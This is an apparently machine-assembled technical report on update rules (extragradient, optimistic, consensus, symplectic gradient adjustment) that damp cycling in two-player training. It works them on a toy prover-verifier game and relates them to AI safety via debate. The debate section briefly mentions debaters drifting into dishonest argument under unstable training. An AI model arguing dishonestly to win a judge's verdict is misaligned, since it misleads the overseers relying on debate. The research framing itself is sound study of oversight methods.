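# Optimistic, extragradient, consensus and symplectic updates in two-player training, and whether they carry over to AI debaters and provers

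## Why gradient training can circle an equilibrium

Machine-learning models usually learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a loss (a number that is high when the model does badly) changes with each parameter, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Two-player training has two models and two losses, and each loss depends on the parameters of both models. The best-known case is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. AI safety researchers have proposed similar contests for supervising capable models, in which two debaters argue before a judge or a prover presents an argument to a verifier.

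Gradient descent on a single loss settles if the steps are small enough. When two players each have their own loss, every step by one changes the other's gradient, and the parameters can circle the equilibrium or spiral away from it. Optimistic gradient descent, extragradient, consensus optimization and symplectic gradient adjustment are four modified update rules that counter this motion.

### The hidden-flaw game

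A prover writes an argument in two steps and hides a flaw in one of them. A verifier has time to check one step. The prover puts the flaw in the first step with probability $1/2+x$, and the verifier checks the first step with probability $1/2+y$. The verifier catches the flaw when the two choices coincide, which happens with probability

$$(1/2+x)(1/2+y)+(1/2-x)(1/2-y)=1/2+2xy.$$

The prover minimises this number and the verifier maximises it. The constant $1/2$ has no effect on any gradient, and the factor 2 only rescales the step size, so we can simplify the payoff to $xy$. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) use the same payoff as their minimal example in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* and note that it is essentially Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

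A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The only one here is $x=y=0$, where both players toss a fair coin and the verifier catches the flaw half the time. If the verifier favours the first step at all, the prover gains by moving the flaw to the second. For neural networks, gradient methods usually can't find a true equilibrium, and one may not exist, so Letcher and colleagues work with a *local* Nash equilibrium, where no small change by one player lowers that player's loss.

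### Simultaneous steps spiral outwards

The hidden-flaw game is a differentiable game, meaning that each player has a loss with continuous second derivatives. Write $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ for the losses and $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the parameters each player controls. The **game gradient** stacks each player's gradient of its own loss with respect to its own parameters:

$$\xi(w_1,w_2)=(\nabla_{w_1}\ell_1,\ \nabla_{w_2}\ell_2).$$

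With $\ell_1=xy$ for the prover and $\ell_2=-xy$ for the verifier, $\xi=(y,-x)$. The baseline training rule, gradient descent-ascent, has each player take an ordinary gradient step on its own loss. If both step at once with step size $h$, then

$$x'=x-hy,\qquad y'=y+hx.$$

Suppose the verifier initially favours the first step, so $y>0$. The prover's updates lower $x$, which shifts the flaw to the second step. Once $x$ is negative, the verifier's updates lower $y$ until the verifier favours the second step. The prover then shifts the flaw back to the first step, the verifier follows, and the cycle repeats.

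The chase also widens. Squaring and adding the two updates, the cross terms $-2hxy$ and $+2hxy$ cancel, leaving

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+h^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$, wherever the players start. With $h=0.1$ the factor is only about 1.005, but over 100 steps it compounds to 1.64. Players that begin at distance 0.1 reach distance 0.5 after about 324 steps, roughly five trips round the equilibrium, and soon after that the formula would assign somebody a negative probability. (A real implementation would have to clip the probabilities or project them back.)

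Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but never reverse it. Cutting $h$ to 0.01 and taking 1,000 steps, which covers about the same angle, still increases the distance from the equilibrium by 5 per cent. As the step size approaches zero, the path approaches a circle, because the game gradient $(y,-x)$ is always at right angles to the line from the equilibrium. In *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain that the players drift outward because each finite step follows the tangent to the circle and so ends outside it.

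Simultaneous gradient steps also spiral outwards in any bilinear game with payoff $x^\top A y$, where $x$ and $y$ are vectors and $A$ is an invertible matrix. A change of coordinates splits the game into separate copies of the $xy$ game, each scaled by a singular value $\sigma$ of $A$. In each copy, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+h^2\sigma^2}$ per step. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Yu, 2019) proves that simultaneous steps always diverge in these games. Giving the players different step sizes does not help, because the growth rate depends on the step sizes only through their product.

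### Alternating steps stay bounded

In practice GAN training often alternates: one network updates, and the other then responds to the updated version. In the hidden-flaw game, with the prover moving first, this changes a single symbol:

$$x'=x-hy,\qquad y'=y+hx'.$$

The quantity $x^2+y^2-hxy$ now stays exactly constant from step to step. (Bailey and colleagues prove the general version with the maximising player going first, which flips the sign of the last term.) For any $h$ below 2, keeping this quantity constant confines the players to an ellipse around the equilibrium. With $h=0.1$ the ellipse is nearly a circle, and the players' distance from the equilibrium stays within about 5 per cent of its starting value. The players no longer spiral, but they do not converge to the equilibrium.

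The average of the iterates does converge, because points spread around a closed loop average out near its centre. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan and Iyengar, 2025) proves that when strategies are constrained, as probabilities are, and some equilibrium lies in the interior, the average over $T$ alternating steps approaches equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$ for a small constant step size. The hidden-flaw game meets both conditions. For simultaneous steps, the paper's numerical worst-case calculations suggest a rate no better than $1/\sqrt{T}$. Convergence of the average is less useful for neural networks, because training normally produces the last iterate, the parameters at the final step, and averaging the parameters of several networks does not in general average their behaviour.

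Most optimisers use momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one and speeds up ordinary training. In *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018), Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues found that any positive momentum made alternating steps diverge in their experiments on a small bilinear game. They also proved that a suitable negative momentum, which subtracts part of the previous step, makes alternating steps converge on bilinear games. Zhang and Yu later showed that this convergence requires at least one player's momentum to be negative, and that simultaneous steps do not converge with any choice of momentum.

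### The game Jacobian and its rotational component

The **game Jacobian** $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the game gradient. It records how each player's gradient responds when any parameter moves, its own or the opponent's. For the hidden-flaw game

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With a single loss the same construction gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter. A game Jacobian need not be symmetric, since its rows come from different losses. Like any square matrix it splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

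$$J=S+A,\qquad S=\tfrac12(J+J^\top),\qquad A=\tfrac12(J-J^\top).$$

*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) bases its analysis on this split and calls $J$ the "Hessian" of the game. If $A$ is zero everywhere, the players are in effect descending a single shared function, and the game is a *potential game*. If $S$ is zero everywhere, it is a *Hamiltonian game*. The name comes from mechanics because, under infinitely small steps, the squared length of the game gradient stays constant, as the energy of an orbiting planet does. The hidden-flaw game is Hamiltonian, and its conserved quantity is the squared distance from equilibrium.

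In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the negative of the other's, $S$ holds each player's curvature in its own parameters, and $A$, the **rotational component**, holds the interaction between the players. A zero-sum game need not have any rotation, though. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of one player minimising $x^2+y^2$ over $x$ while the other maximises it over $y$. Neither player's gradient depends on what the other does, so there is no rotation.

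The split depends on the coordinates. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) makes this objection, and adds that one cannot in general write a game's gradient as the gradient of a potential game plus that of a Hamiltonian game. The hidden-flaw game shows the dependence. Suppose each player stores a logit, an unbounded number that the logistic function converts into a probability, which is closer to how a language model stores its choices. $S$ is then nonzero wherever $x$ and $y$ are both nonzero, although the players and the payoff are the same. At the equilibrium itself, $S$ is still zero and the turning remains, at one-sixteenth of its earlier speed.

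### Imaginary eigenvalues mean rotation

Close to an equilibrium $w^*$, the game gradient is approximately $J(w-w^*)$, where $J$ is its Jacobian at $w^*$, so the eigenvalues of $J$ determine the motion. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) describes this motion for infinitely small steps. Along a direction with a positive real eigenvalue $\lambda$, the distance to $w^*$ shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$. A pair of imaginary eigenvalues $\pm ib$ gives pure rotation at angular speed $b$. A complex pair $a\pm ib$ with $a>0$ gives an inward spiral.

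The Hessian of a single loss is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and plain gradient descent does not rotate near a minimum. If the step is too long, it can overshoot and move back and forth along a line. The Jacobian of the hidden-flaw game has eigenvalues $\pm i$, which produce rotation.

With finite steps, simultaneous descent-ascent multiplies the component belonging to an eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-h\lambda$. For $\lambda=i$ that number has absolute value $\sqrt{1+h^2}$, the growth factor found above. If the eigenvalue has a positive real part $a$, convergence is possible, but only for

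$$h<\frac{2a}{a^2+b^2},$$

a condition that Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, derive with the opposite sign convention. The bound gets tight quickly as rotation comes to dominate. Add a weak pull towards the centre to the hidden-flaw game, $0.005x^2$ in the prover's loss and $0.005y^2$ in the verifier's, so that the eigenvalues become $0.01\pm i$. Now $h$ has to stay below about 0.02. Even at the best choice, near 0.01, halving the distance to equilibrium takes almost 14,000 steps. Without the interaction between the players, the same weak pull would allow $h=100$ and reach the centre in a single step. So rotation can be expensive even in games where training does eventually converge.

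There is some reason to expect circling outside toy games. Berard and colleagues found rotation in GANs trained on image data, including eigenvalues with large imaginary parts.

### Debaters and provers

Nobody can differentiate a judge's verdict with respect to the words a language model sampled, so training relies on a **policy gradient**, an estimate of how expected reward changes with the model's parameters, computed from sampled outputs and their rewards. The policy is the model's probability distribution over outputs. The basic estimate multiplies each sample's reward by the gradient of that sample's log-probability. It is correct on average but very noisy. In the hidden-flaw game at $x=0$, $y=0.1$, the probability of catching the flaw has a true slope of 0.2 in $x$, but an estimate from one round of play is 2, −2 or 0.

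Most such training also uses **KL regularisation**, which penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model before reinforcement learning began. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It acts much like the weak pull in the example above. For a prover whose reference policy is a fair coin, the penalty near the centre is approximately $2x^2$ times the weight the trainer gives it, so it adds to the symmetric part of the Jacobian and damps rotation. If the reference policy is not itself an equilibrium, the penalty also moves the point where training settles.

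**Debate training** is reinforcement learning in which models argue before a judge and are rewarded according to its verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the basic form in *AI safety via debate*. In this zero-sum game, two agents see a question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements before a human judge picks the winner. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case honest argument should win at equilibrium. They separately hope that some version of gradient descent finds approximate equilibria and is stable around them. If training is unstable, they suggest, the agents might become honest, lose the ability to defend against dishonesty, and then start losing to whatever dishonest behaviour appears. This is the same kind of cycling as in the hidden-flaw game, except that the agents' skills change instead of their probabilities.

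In a **prover-verifier game**, a prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, and the verifier is rewarded for reaching the correct answer. The hidden-flaw game is a simplified case in which the prover is always hiding something. In general, the game need not be zero-sum, because both players do well when the prover has a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Part of the interaction is then cooperative and belongs to the symmetric part of the Jacobian, so the fact that two toy players circle does not imply that a prover and a verifier will.

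Two questions remain about real systems. Does training debaters and provers against each other produce this kind of rotation, and is it strong enough to matter next to sampling noise and the KL penalty? If so, could a different update remove it using policy-gradient estimates, since exact gradients are not available?

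## The four update rules worked on one game

The hidden-flaw game is small enough to work through every rule by hand. At step size $h=0.1$, simultaneous gradient descent-ascent multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01 at each step. To converge, a rule must bring this factor below 1. All four rules do this by adding a correction to the game gradient $\xi$. They differ in how much computation the correction takes and in how it behaves when the game is not purely rotational.

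### Extragradient

An ordinary step drifts outwards because it takes the gradient at its starting point and follows the tangent. Suppose the players could use the gradient at the end of the step instead:

$$w'=w-h\,\xi(w').$$

This is the *proximal point* method. In the hidden-flaw game we can rearrange it as $w=w'+h\,\xi(w')$. Since $\xi(w')$ is at right angles to $w'$ and has the same length, $|w|^2=(1+h^2)|w'|^2$. Each step now shrinks the players' distance from the origin by the same factor by which it grew before. But $w'$ appears on both sides of the equation, so with neural networks each step would require solving for $w'$ numerically.

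**Extragradient** guesses $w'$ with an ordinary step, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the original point:

$$\tilde w=w-h\,\xi(w),\qquad w'=w-h\,\xi(\tilde w).$$

Korpelevich proposed the extragradient rule in 1976 to find saddle points. According to *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations* (Chavdarova, Jordan and Zampetakis, 2021), she also proved that it converges on a broad class of problems, but did not say how fast.

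In the hidden-flaw game the trial point is $\tilde x=x-hy$, $\tilde y=y+hx$, so the real step is

$$x'=x-h\tilde y=(1-h^2)x-hy,\qquad y'=y+h\tilde x=(1-h^2)y+hx.$$

Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel again:

$$x'^2+y'^2=\left[(1-h^2)^2+h^2\right](x^2+y^2)=(1-h^2+h^4)(x^2+y^2).$$

For $h=0.1$, the factor is 0.9901, and about 0.61 of the original distance remains after 100 steps. The factor is below 1 for any $h$ below 1.

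A single step shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose the prover is at $x=0$ and the verifier is at $y=0.1$, so the verifier checks the first step of the argument 60 per cent of the time. An ordinary update moves the prover to $-0.01$ and leaves the verifier where it was. Extragradient also moves the prover to $-0.01$, but it computes the verifier's gradient at the prover's trial position, where the prover has already started moving the flaw to the second step. This moves the verifier to 0.099, and that difference of 0.001 is enough to make the players spiral inward instead of outward.

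Each step requires two gradient evaluations per player. The trainer also has to keep a copy of the original parameters while computing the gradients at the trial point.

### The optimistic rule

Popov found a cheaper version in 1980. Instead of computing a fresh gradient for the trial step, it reuses the gradient from the previous trial point:

$$\tilde w_t=w_t-h\,\xi(\tilde w_{t-1}),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-h\,\xi(\tilde w_t).$$

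Only $\xi(\tilde w_t)$ is new, so there is one gradient evaluation per step, a saving that *Generalized Optimistic Methods for Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems* (2022) presents as the difference between the two methods. We can also eliminate $w_t$ and follow the trial points alone. Dropping the tildes, they obey

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-2h\,\xi(w_t)+h\,\xi(w_{t-1}),$$

which is the usual form of the **optimistic gradient** rule: step along twice the current gradient minus the previous one.

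Researchers in online learning arrived at the same formula by another route. An online learner chooses parameters repeatedly and sees the gradient $g_t$ of each loss only after it has chosen. A standard method, follow-the-regularised-leader, picks the parameters that would have done best against all past gradients, with a penalty of $|w|^2/2h$ to keep them small. The solution is $w_{t+1}=-h(g_1+\dots+g_t)$, which is ordinary gradient descent started from zero. If the learner knew the next gradient it would add that to the sum as well. It doesn't, so it adds a prediction $m_{t+1}$. Subtracting the formula for $w_t$ from the formula for $w_{t+1}$ then gives

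$$w_{t+1}=w_t-h\,(g_t+m_{t+1}-m_t).$$

The simplest prediction is that the next gradient will equal the latest one. Setting $m_{t+1}=g_t$ gives the optimistic rule. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues brought this rule into GAN training in *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) and credited it to Rakhlin and Sridharan's 2013 work on "predictable sequences". The prediction is reasonable because the gradient changes little from one step to the next when both players learn in small, stable steps. An average of several recent gradients can also serve as the prediction.

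For the hidden-flaw game it helps to write the two parameters as one complex number, $z=x+iy$. The game gradient $(y,-x)$ becomes $-iz$, and an ordinary step multiplies $z$ by $1+ih$. The optimistic rule becomes

$$z_{t+1}=(1+2ih)\,z_t-ih\,z_{t-1}.$$

Trying $z_t=\lambda^t$ gives the quadratic $\lambda^2-(1+2ih)\lambda+ih=0$, whose roots are

$$\lambda=\tfrac12\left(1\pm\sqrt{1-4h^2}\right)+ih,\qquad |\lambda|^2=\tfrac12\left(1\pm\sqrt{1-4h^2}\right).$$

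The formula for $|\lambda|^2$ holds for $h$ up to one half. At $h=0.1$ the squared moduli are about 0.9899 and 0.0101, so the second root's contribution becomes negligible within a few steps and the first root determines the rate of convergence. If the first update is an ordinary step, because no previous gradient exists yet, about 0.61 of the distance remains after 100 steps. This is the same as for extragradient, but the optimistic update uses half as many gradient evaluations. However, it converges over a smaller range of step sizes. Its larger root leaves the unit circle once $h$ exceeds $1/\sqrt3$, about 0.58, while extragradient converges for any $h$ below 1.

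The trainer must store one previous gradient for each player, which takes about as much memory as ordinary momentum. Each player uses only its own gradients.

Papers use the names of these rules inconsistently. Daskalakis and colleagues call the one-gradient rule *optimistic mirror descent*, but *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) uses that name for an algorithm that computes the gradient twice per step, which this report calls extragradient. "Mirror" means that the update measures the length of a step with something other than ordinary squared distance, for instance a KL divergence when the parameters are probabilities. *Acceleration in Policy Optimization* (2023) groups both rules together as variants of a method that acts on a predicted gradient.

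### Consensus optimization

At an equilibrium of the kind gradient methods can find, the game gradient is zero. So one could forget about the players' losses and minimise half the squared length of the game gradient,

$$L(w)=\tfrac12|\xi(w)|^2,\qquad \nabla L=J^\top\xi.$$

Descending $L$ on its own is known as Hamiltonian gradient descent, and it converges in the hidden-flaw game because $L$ there is just half the squared distance from equilibrium. In general it is a poor idea. Mescheder and colleagues point out that it can settle at an unstable point, or at a local minimum of $L$ where the gradient is not zero at all, and they found that it worked badly in practice. They therefore kept the game gradient and added the new term to it:

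$$w'=w-h\,(\xi+\gamma J^\top\xi),\qquad \gamma>0.$$

This is **consensus optimization**. It amounts to adding the same penalty $\gamma L$ to each player's loss, and it is named for this shared term.

In the hidden-flaw game $J^\top\xi=(x,y)$. Each step is

$$x'=(1-h\gamma)x-hy,\qquad y'=(1-h\gamma)y+hx,$$

and the squared distance changes by a factor of $(1-h\gamma)^2+h^2$. With $\gamma=1$ and $h=0.1$ that is $0.81+0.01=0.82$. After 100 steps about one twenty-thousandth of the distance remains.

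The extra term needs second derivatives, but not the whole matrix $J$, which would be too large to compute for a neural network. Software can compute $L$ by backpropagation and then backpropagate through that computation to get $J^\top\xi$. The first pass has to stay in memory until the second has finished. The two players' updates are also no longer independent, because the prover's update now includes the derivative of the verifier's gradient with respect to the prover's parameters. When the gradient is estimated from samples, squaring it adds its variance to the estimate of $L$. Mescheder and colleagues note that this bias is inversely proportional to the batch size.

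### Symplectic gradient adjustment

Balduzzi and colleagues started from the two kinds of game that are easy to solve. Following $\xi$ works in a potential game, where $A=0$. In a Hamiltonian game, where $S=0$, the gradient of $L$ equals $A^\top\xi$ and descending $L$ works. They wanted one update that would do the right thing in both cases, and **symplectic gradient adjustment** (SGA) gets there by using only the rotational component in the correction:

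$$w'=w-h\,(\xi+\gamma A^\top\xi).$$

The correction vanishes if $A=0$ and is the descent direction on $L$ if $S=0$. Because $A$ is antisymmetric, $\xi^\top A^\top\xi=0$, so the correction is perpendicular to the game gradient. It therefore changes the update's direction but not its component along $\xi$. The term "symplectic" comes from the geometry of classical mechanics. Letcher and colleagues report that Gemp and Mahadevan independently discovered the same update in 2018 and called it "crossing-the-curl".

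In a two-player zero-sum game, the prover's part of the correction $A^\top\xi$ is the gradient, with respect to the prover's parameters, of half the squared length of the *verifier's* gradient. The verifier's part is the same with the roles swapped. So SGA pushes each player towards parameters where the other has less to gain from a small change. Consensus optimization does this too, and also penalises the length of each player's own gradient.

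In the hidden-flaw game $S=0$, so SGA and consensus optimization coincide, and SGA with weight 1 also gives 0.82. The verifier's gradient has length $|x|$, so the correction adds $x^2/2$ to the prover's loss. Near the centre, this term has the same pull as a KL penalty with weight one quarter and a fair coin as the reference policy. The KL penalty pulls toward the equilibrium only if the trainer chose the right reference policy, whereas SGA derives its pull from the game.

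An update like this can make a player act against its own interest. At $x=0.01$, $y=0.1$, the flaw is slightly more common in the first step, so the verifier would do better to check that step more often. Its own gradient raises $y$ by 0.001, but the correction lowers $y$ by 0.01, so the verifier ends up checking the first step less. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge and accept this because they care about reaching a stable point, not about the players' losses along the way.

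The implementation computes $A^\top\xi$ as half the difference between $J^\top\xi$ and $J\xi$. According to Letcher and colleagues, these two products of a Jacobian with a vector take two passes of backpropagation.

### The numbers side by side

| Rule | Work per step | Extra storage | Squared distance per step, $h=0.1$ | Distance left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous descent-ascent | 1 gradient | none | 1.01 | 1.64 |
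| Extragradient | 2 gradients | starting parameters | 0.9901 | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 1 gradient | previous gradient | 0.9899 | 0.61 |
| Consensus, weight 1 | 1 gradient, 1 Jacobian product | first backward pass | 0.82 | 0.00005 |
| SGA, weight 1 | 1 gradient, 2 Jacobian products | first backward pass | 0.82 | 0.00005 |

The large gap in this table comes from the weight $\gamma$, not from the second derivatives. If we set $\gamma=h$ in consensus optimization or SGA, the factor becomes $(1-h^2)^2+h^2$, which is the same as extragradient's. Extragradient can also use a trial step of length $\tau$ that differs from its real step of length $h$. In the hidden-flaw game this multiplies $z$ by $1-h\tau+ih$, so a trial step of length 1 and a real step of length 0.1 also give a factor of 0.82, without any second derivatives.

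Zhang and Yu found that this generalised extragradient converges fastest on bilinear games with a very short real step and a much longer trial step. In theory, a trial step of $\tau=10$ and a real step of $h=0.1$ would cut the distance to the equilibrium tenfold at every update. But from $x=0$, $y=0.1$ the trial step would land at $x=-1$, where the prover's probability of putting the flaw in the first step is minus one half. The gradient formula still gives a useful update there because the game is exactly bilinear. In a neural network, a gradient measured that far away may have little to do with the game near the current parameters.

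All of these corrections help most where ordinary steps are slowest. In the version of the game with a weak pull towards the centre, the baseline takes almost 14,000 steps to halve the distance, while SGA with weight 1 and $h=0.5$ takes two and extragradient with $h=0.7$ takes five.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared SGA with the optimistic rule on the payoff $w_1^\top w_2$, the vector version of the hidden-flaw game, over learning rates from 0.01 to 1.75. The optimistic rule was faster at its best learning rate, but SGA converged over a wider range. They reported that the optimistic rule diverged outside the interval from 0.3 to 1.2. The upper limit fits the value of 0.58 derived above if their learning rate corresponds to $2h$. The lower limit can't be real divergence, because the optimistic rule converges in this game for every small step size. Each run stopped after 250 steps, which at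 the smallest learning rate removes at most about 1 per cent of the distance to the equilibrium. The comparison shows that SGA is less sensitive to the learning rate here, but part of its advantage at low rates comes from giving its adjustment term a weight of 1, which does not shrink with the learning rate.

### The term all four share

For a small step we can expand the gradient at extragradient's trial point to first order:

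$$\xi(w-h\,\xi)\approx\xi-hJ\xi.$$

The optimistic rule has the same expansion. Its direction is $\xi_t+(\xi_t-\xi_{t-1})$. The difference between the two successive gradients is approximately $J$ times the last movement, which was roughly $-h\,\xi$, so the direction is approximately $\xi-hJ\xi$. The second-derivative correction therefore comes from two first derivatives that training computes anyway.

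Now split the Jacobian into $J=S+A$ and use $-A=A^\top$. The directions are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{extragradient, optimistic:}\quad & \xi-hS\xi+hA^\top\xi\\
\text{consensus:}\quad & \xi+\gamma S\xi+\gamma A^\top\xi\\
\text{SGA:}\quad & \xi+\gamma A^\top\xi
\end{aligned}$$

Every line contains $A^\top\xi$ with a positive sign, and this term cancels the outward drift. In a purely rotational game with a linear gradient, $\xi=A(w-w^*)$, so the term is $A^\top A(w-w^*)$. The matrix $A^\top A$ has no negative eigenvalues, so subtracting the term never moves the players away from the equilibrium.

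The rules differ first in the size of their corrections. For extragradient and the optimistic rule, the correction is proportional to $h$ and disappears as the steps get smaller. Chavdarova and colleagues show that in the limit both follow the same differential equation as gradient descent-ascent, whose solutions circle the hidden-flaw equilibrium forever. They had to keep the terms of order $h$ to tell the methods apart. Consensus optimization and SGA with a fixed weight change the limiting equation, so the path spirals inwards however small the steps are.

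Negative momentum and lookahead damp rotation in related ways. Lookahead runs a copy of the players forward for several ordinary steps, then moves the real parameters part of the way to where the copy ended up. With two steps, this gives a correction of the same form as extragradient's.

### One player at the top of a hill

The other difference is the sign of $S\xi$, which has no effect in the hidden-flaw game because $S$ is zero there. A game with one player and no rotation isolates it. Suppose the player minimises $-x^2/2$. This loss is highest at $x=0$, so any sensible method should leave that point.

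Here $\xi=-x$, $J=S=-1$ and $A=0$. Gradient descent gives $x'=(1+h)x$, so the player moves away from the maximum. SGA has nothing to correct and takes the identical step. Extragradient gives $x'=(1+h+h^2)x$ and leaves slightly faster. Consensus optimization gives

$$x'=\left[1-h(\gamma-1)\right]x.$$

With a weight below 1, the player still moves away from the maximum, but more slowly than under gradient descent. With a weight above 1, it moves towards the maximum and, for small enough steps, converges to it. At $\gamma=2$ and $h=0.1$, it covers a tenth of the remaining distance at each step. This happens because the gradient is zero at a maximum as well as at a minimum, and the penalty $L$ does not distinguish between them. Balduzzi and colleagues give this counterexample with an arbitrary curvature $\kappa$, for which the critical weight is $1/\kappa$, so a sharper maximum attracts the player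 at a smaller weight.

Something similar happens in a cooperative game where both players minimise $xy$. The origin is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can gain by moving alone, but both gain if one increases its parameter while the other decreases its own. Consensus optimization with a weight above 1 converges to the origin anyway. SGA reduces to gradient descent, because the game has no rotation, and moves away from the origin from almost every starting point. Letcher and colleagues use this game to argue that an algorithm should look for *stable fixed points* instead of Nash equilibria. At a stable fixed point, the game gradient is zero, $J$ is invertible and $S$ has no negative eigenvalue. The origin meets these conditions in the hidden-flaw game but not in the cooperative game.

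At a local Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, $S$ has no negative eigenvalues, so the extra term in consensus optimization speeds up convergence there and does not misdirect the updates. This guarantee does not extend to prover-verifier games, because they are partly cooperative.

### The alignment test

SGA has a failure of its own, which appears when a weak push away from a point meets strong rotation around it. Give each player in the hidden-flaw game a slight reason to leave the centre by adding $-\epsilon x^2/2$ to the prover's loss and $-\epsilon y^2/2$ to the verifier's. Now $S=-\epsilon I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the equilibrium at the centre is unstable. SGA's direction has an outward part and a rotating part:

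$$\xi+\gamma A^\top\xi=(\gamma-\epsilon)\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}+(1+\epsilon\gamma)\begin{pmatrix}y\\-x\end{pmatrix}.$$

The players step against this direction, so if $\gamma>\epsilon$ they move inwards and, with small steps, converge to a point that both have an incentive to leave. With $\epsilon=0.01$, any weight above 0.01 is too large.

Balduzzi and colleagues respond by letting the sign of the weight vary. Their alignment test takes two inner products with $J^\top\xi$, the direction in which the game gradient lengthens fastest:

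$$\operatorname{sign}(\gamma)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\langle\xi,J^\top\xi\rangle\cdot\langle A^\top\xi,J^\top\xi\rangle\right).$$

The first product equals $\xi^\top S\xi$. A small ordinary step shortens the game gradient if this product is positive, as happens near a stable point, and lengthens it if the product is negative, as happens near an unstable one. The sign of the second product shows whether a small step along the correction would shorten or lengthen the gradient. When the two signs agree, the weight stays positive. When an ordinary step moves away from a fixed point and the correction moves towards it, the weight becomes negative and the correction helps the players escape. The test adds little computation because SGA has already computed $J^\top\xi$.

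In the unstable game the first product is $-\epsilon|\xi|^2$ and the second is $|\xi|^2$, so the test correctly gives a negative weight. In the original hidden-flaw game the first product is exactly zero, so the test does not determine the sign. The published algorithm therefore divides the result by the number of parameters and adds 0.1 before taking the sign, which favours a positive weight when the result is close to zero.

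That constant stops the test from working in this game. With two parameters and $\epsilon=0.01$, the algorithm takes the sign of $0.1-0.005|\xi|^4$. This is positive wherever the game gradient is shorter than about 2.1, and since $x$ and $y$ can't exceed one half, it is positive everywhere in the game. The algorithm therefore keeps its weight at $+1$ and converges to the unstable point, just as it would have without the test. A smaller constant would shrink the region where this happens but not remove it, because the game gradient goes to zero at the fixed point, and close enough to that point any positive constant is larger than the $|\xi|^4$ term.

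The same idea can fix consensus optimization. *Aligned* consensus optimization multiplies the correction by the sign of $\langle\xi,J^\top\xi\rangle$, which is negative on the hill $-x^2/2$, so the player moves away from the top. The aligned version still distorts ordinary minimisation. If a loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in another, consensus optimization with weight 1 changes these to effective curvatures of 2 and 10,100. The steep direction then limits the step size, and progress along the shallow direction becomes about fifty times slower relative to the steep one.

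Neither test is reliable near a saddle, where $S$ has eigenvalues of both signs and the inner product $\langle\xi,J^\top\xi\rangle$ can be positive or negative. Letcher and colleagues prove that, from a random starting point, SGA with a small enough weight and step size almost never converges to a saddle at which $J$ has an eigenvalue with negative real part. The proof needs no alignment test, but it doesn't cover the large weight that made SGA so fast on the hidden-flaw game.

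## Proofs for convex-concave games

In the hidden-flaw game, neither player's loss curves in its own parameter. Most of the general theorems cover **convex-concave games**, which are zero-sum games whose payoff is convex in the minimising player's parameters and concave in the maximising player's. Against a fixed opponent, each player then faces an ordinary problem in which every local optimum is also a global one. For the game gradient this means

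$$\langle \xi(w)-\xi(v),\ w-v\rangle\ge 0\quad\text{for all }w\text{ and }v.$$

A gradient with this property is *monotone*. If $v$ is the equilibrium $w^*$, where the gradient is zero, the inequality means that a small gradient step never points away from $w^*$, though it can be perpendicular to the line from $w^*$, as in the hidden-flaw game. Neural network losses are not convex-concave, so these theorems only show how the rules handle rotation when there are no other difficulties. The theorems before the discussion of sampling noise below all assume exact gradients.

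### Why the implicit step contracts

The implicit, or proximal point, step from $w$ to $w'$ satisfies $w=w'+h\,\xi(w')$. Subtracting $w^*$ from both sides and squaring gives

$$|w-w^*|^2=|w'-w^*|^2+2h\,\langle\xi(w'),w'-w^*\rangle+h^2|\xi(w')|^2.$$

Monotonicity makes the middle term nonnegative, and the last term is positive unless the players are already at an equilibrium. The new distance is therefore smaller than the old one for any step size.

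The size of the reduction depends on the game. In a bilinear game $x^\top Ay$ with invertible $A$, the middle term is zero and the gradient's length is at least $\sigma_{\min}$ times the distance to equilibrium, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $A$. Each step then divides the squared distance by at least $1+h^2\sigma_{\min}^2$. In a *strongly* convex-concave game, each player's loss has curvature at least $\mu>0$ in that player's parameters. The middle term is then at least $2h\mu|w'-w^*|^2$, and each step divides the squared distance by at least $1+2h\mu$.

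Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, use the proximal step as a benchmark for the practical rules. They prove that one step of extragradient or of the optimistic rule ends very close to the proximal point, with an error that shrinks faster than $h^2$. For extragradient in the hidden-flaw game we can read this off the numbers that multiply $z=x+iy$:

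$$\begin{aligned}
\text{proximal point:}\quad & \frac{1}{1-ih}=1+ih-h^2-ih^3+\dots\\
\text{extragradient:}\quad & 1+ih-h^2\\
\text{ordinary step:}\quad & 1+ih
\end{aligned}$$

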